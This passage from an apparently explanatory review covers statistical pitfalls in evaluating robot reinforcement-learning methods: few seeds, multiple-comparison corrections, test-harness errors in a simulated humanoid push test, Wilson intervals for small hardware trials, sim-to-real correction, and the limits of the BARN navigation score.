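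None of the studies described so far compares a reward curriculum, a constrained method and gradient projection on the same tasks. Freitag and colleagues did not test constraints or gradient projection, and Munn and colleagues tested neither curricula nor constraints.

Results from separate studies cannot fill this gap, because the robots, rewards and algorithms differ. A direct comparison would also need care, since Freitag and colleagues used SAC and TD3, while GCR-PPO is built on PPO. One option is to use PPO for every method. Researchers could train a policy with the curriculum, measure how much energy it uses and set that amount as the limit for the constrained method. For GCR-PPO, they could adjust the energy term until the policy used about the same amount, then compare success rates across the three methods.

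### What three to ten seeds can show

Training the same method twice can give very different policies, so researchers repeat it with several seeds. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, a 95% confidence interval for the average is

M ± t · s / √n

where M is the average over n runs, s is their standard deviation and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks.

| Runs | t | Half-width of the interval |
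|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 s |

Three runs can be enough to detect a very large effect. Staged TD3 scored 0.77 ± 0.05 on finger-spin in 2026, which gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.89, well above the baseline's 0.46. On fish-swim it scored 0.38 ± 0.22, which gives an interval of −0.17 to 0.93, too wide to show how well the method performed.

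In the earlier curriculum study, eight of 60 comparisons were clear, meaning that the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means did not overlap. With four seeds and equal spreads, a clear difference has a p-value of about 0.03 or less. Sixty comparisons would produce about two such results by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all eight. With three seeds, a clear difference would have a p-value of about 0.07 or less, which is weaker evidence.

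The formula is less reliable when most runs succeed and a few fail completely. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's runs on a simple navigation task did very badly. An experimenter would miss such a failure about 60% of the time with ten runs and 86% of the time with three. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say even 30 can be too few.

Bad luck can also make a good method look poor. One program in *RLDISCOVER* either solved its task with a score of about −130 or failed with −200. It averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, with two failures in each case.

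Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading results from a few training runs can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The published ranking of two of the algorithms may have been reversed. Estimating the median score across games precisely took 50 to 100 runs. Reporting the best score during training instead of the final one changed results by more than the real difference between the algorithms.

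Few projects can complete that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend pooling results across tasks and reporting bootstrap intervals. The bootstrap redraws the existing runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of those scores forms the interval. With only three runs per task, these intervals are too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is steadier than the ordinary mean, but Patterson and colleagues warn that it can discard the failures that matter. If a robot occasionally learns to drive into walls, its worst runs should be reported separately.

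Pairing runs can make a comparison more precise without adding more runs. If both methods face the same random maps and starting positions, the researcher can analyse the difference within each pair, which removes some of the variation caused by those maps and positions.

Testing many tasks also raises the chance of a false positive. GCR-PPO was significantly better than PPO on four of 13 simulator tasks and significantly worse on one, with a threshold of 0.05 for each test. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0038. Only the gain on the running humanoid task, with a p-value of 0.00024, remains significant. The other three gains had p-values between 0.022 and 0.028, and the loss had a p-value of 0.043.

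*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares networks with and without memory in small grid worlds, separates the sources of error. Its three pilot seeds were enough to support only claims of a gap of about 20 percentage points or more. Judging each run by whether it had learned the skill required far more data, with 93 seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference. Extra test episodes reduce the noise in each run's score, but only extra seeds average out the differences between runs, and claims about unfamiliar maps require more maps.

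### Test errors that more samples do not cure

More data cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Bora found three such errors while testing his simulated humanoid, and they could occur in any similar test.

In the first, the program reset all the robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them, so every robot was at about the same point in its stride when the push came. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, but a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. The weaker push probably came at a worse point in the stride. Adding more robots would only have given a more precise figure for that one point.

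Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which was longer than a full step cycle. The robots now fell more often when pushed harder.

| Push | Falls while walking | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

An apparent difference between pushes from the left and the right also disappeared.

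The second error came from measuring a skill during training, when the program adds random noise to the robot's actions. The recorded foot height was 61–69% of its target, but without the noise the robot did not lift its foot at all. Noise of about 40° in the ankle commands had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised its centre of mass while it still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Bora's remedy is to test without noise and count height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton.

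Exploration noise probably affects the curriculum results too, since Freitag and colleagues report averages over the last 50,000 training steps. The noise lowers the performance of staged TD3 and its baseline by about the same amount, but it makes comparisons between TD3 and SAC less reliable.

The third error was in the logic. The test program looked for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, and Bora read the result as the push the robot could survive in every direction. In another direction, 38% of the robots fell. To show what the robot can survive in every direction, the program has to find the limit for each direction and report the lowest.

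### From simulation to hardware

Tests on real robots avoid the simulator's errors but usually involve few trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for success rates, which works better with small numbers than the usual formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In Wang and colleagues' physical test, the policy trained with the teacher succeeded in 5 of 5 trials and the one with expert weights in 2 of 5. The intervals are 57–100% and 12–77%. They describe only the particular policies tested, and retraining with either method could give a better or worse one.

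Narrowing such intervals takes a lot of robot time. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, and even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of 83%. Graded scores can help, because they record how close a failed attempt came to success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a case in which 18 trials with a graded score established a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with sequential testing, in which researchers analyse results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The graded score should not simply repeat the training reward, because it would then reward the same exploits.

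*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates how simulated trials can also supplement real ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated situations. Researchers repeat 40 of them on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 70%, compared with 85% in simulation. Subtracting this 15-point gap from 80% gives an estimate of 65%. The correction depends on only 40 pairs, and it is most precise when the simulator and the real robot fail in the same situations.

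Rankings of methods can change between simulation and hardware. The teacher-trained vehicle pitched more than the expert-weights vehicle in simulation but slightly less on the real course. Neither Freitag and colleagues nor Munn and colleagues tested real robots, so it is unknown whether their gains would carry over to hardware.

Shared benchmarks at least let different groups use the same maps and scoring rule. One current example for navigation is BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation), which has 300 public simulated maps and has also given rise to a series of competitions. Its score for each trial is

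S · OT / clip(AT, 2OT, 8OT)

where S is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise, AT is the time it took and OT is the optimal time. The clip function raises AT to 2OT if it is lower and reduces it to 8OT if it is higher. A successful trial therefore scores between 0.125 and 0.5, and any robot that arrives within twice the optimal time gets the full 0.5.

*CeDR-Nav* (2026) reports a BARN score of 0.4313 for a new navigation method and 0.4200 for a rival, DRL-DCLP. Their success rates were 86.33% and 84.00%, so both averaged about 0.5 per success, and the score added almost no information beyond the success rate. The collision rates differed more, at 3.00% and 6.67%, but BARN scores crashes and timeouts alike as zero. The score also leaves out energy use and smoothness, so a method that made a robot drive more gently without changing how often it arrived would probably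 gain nothing.
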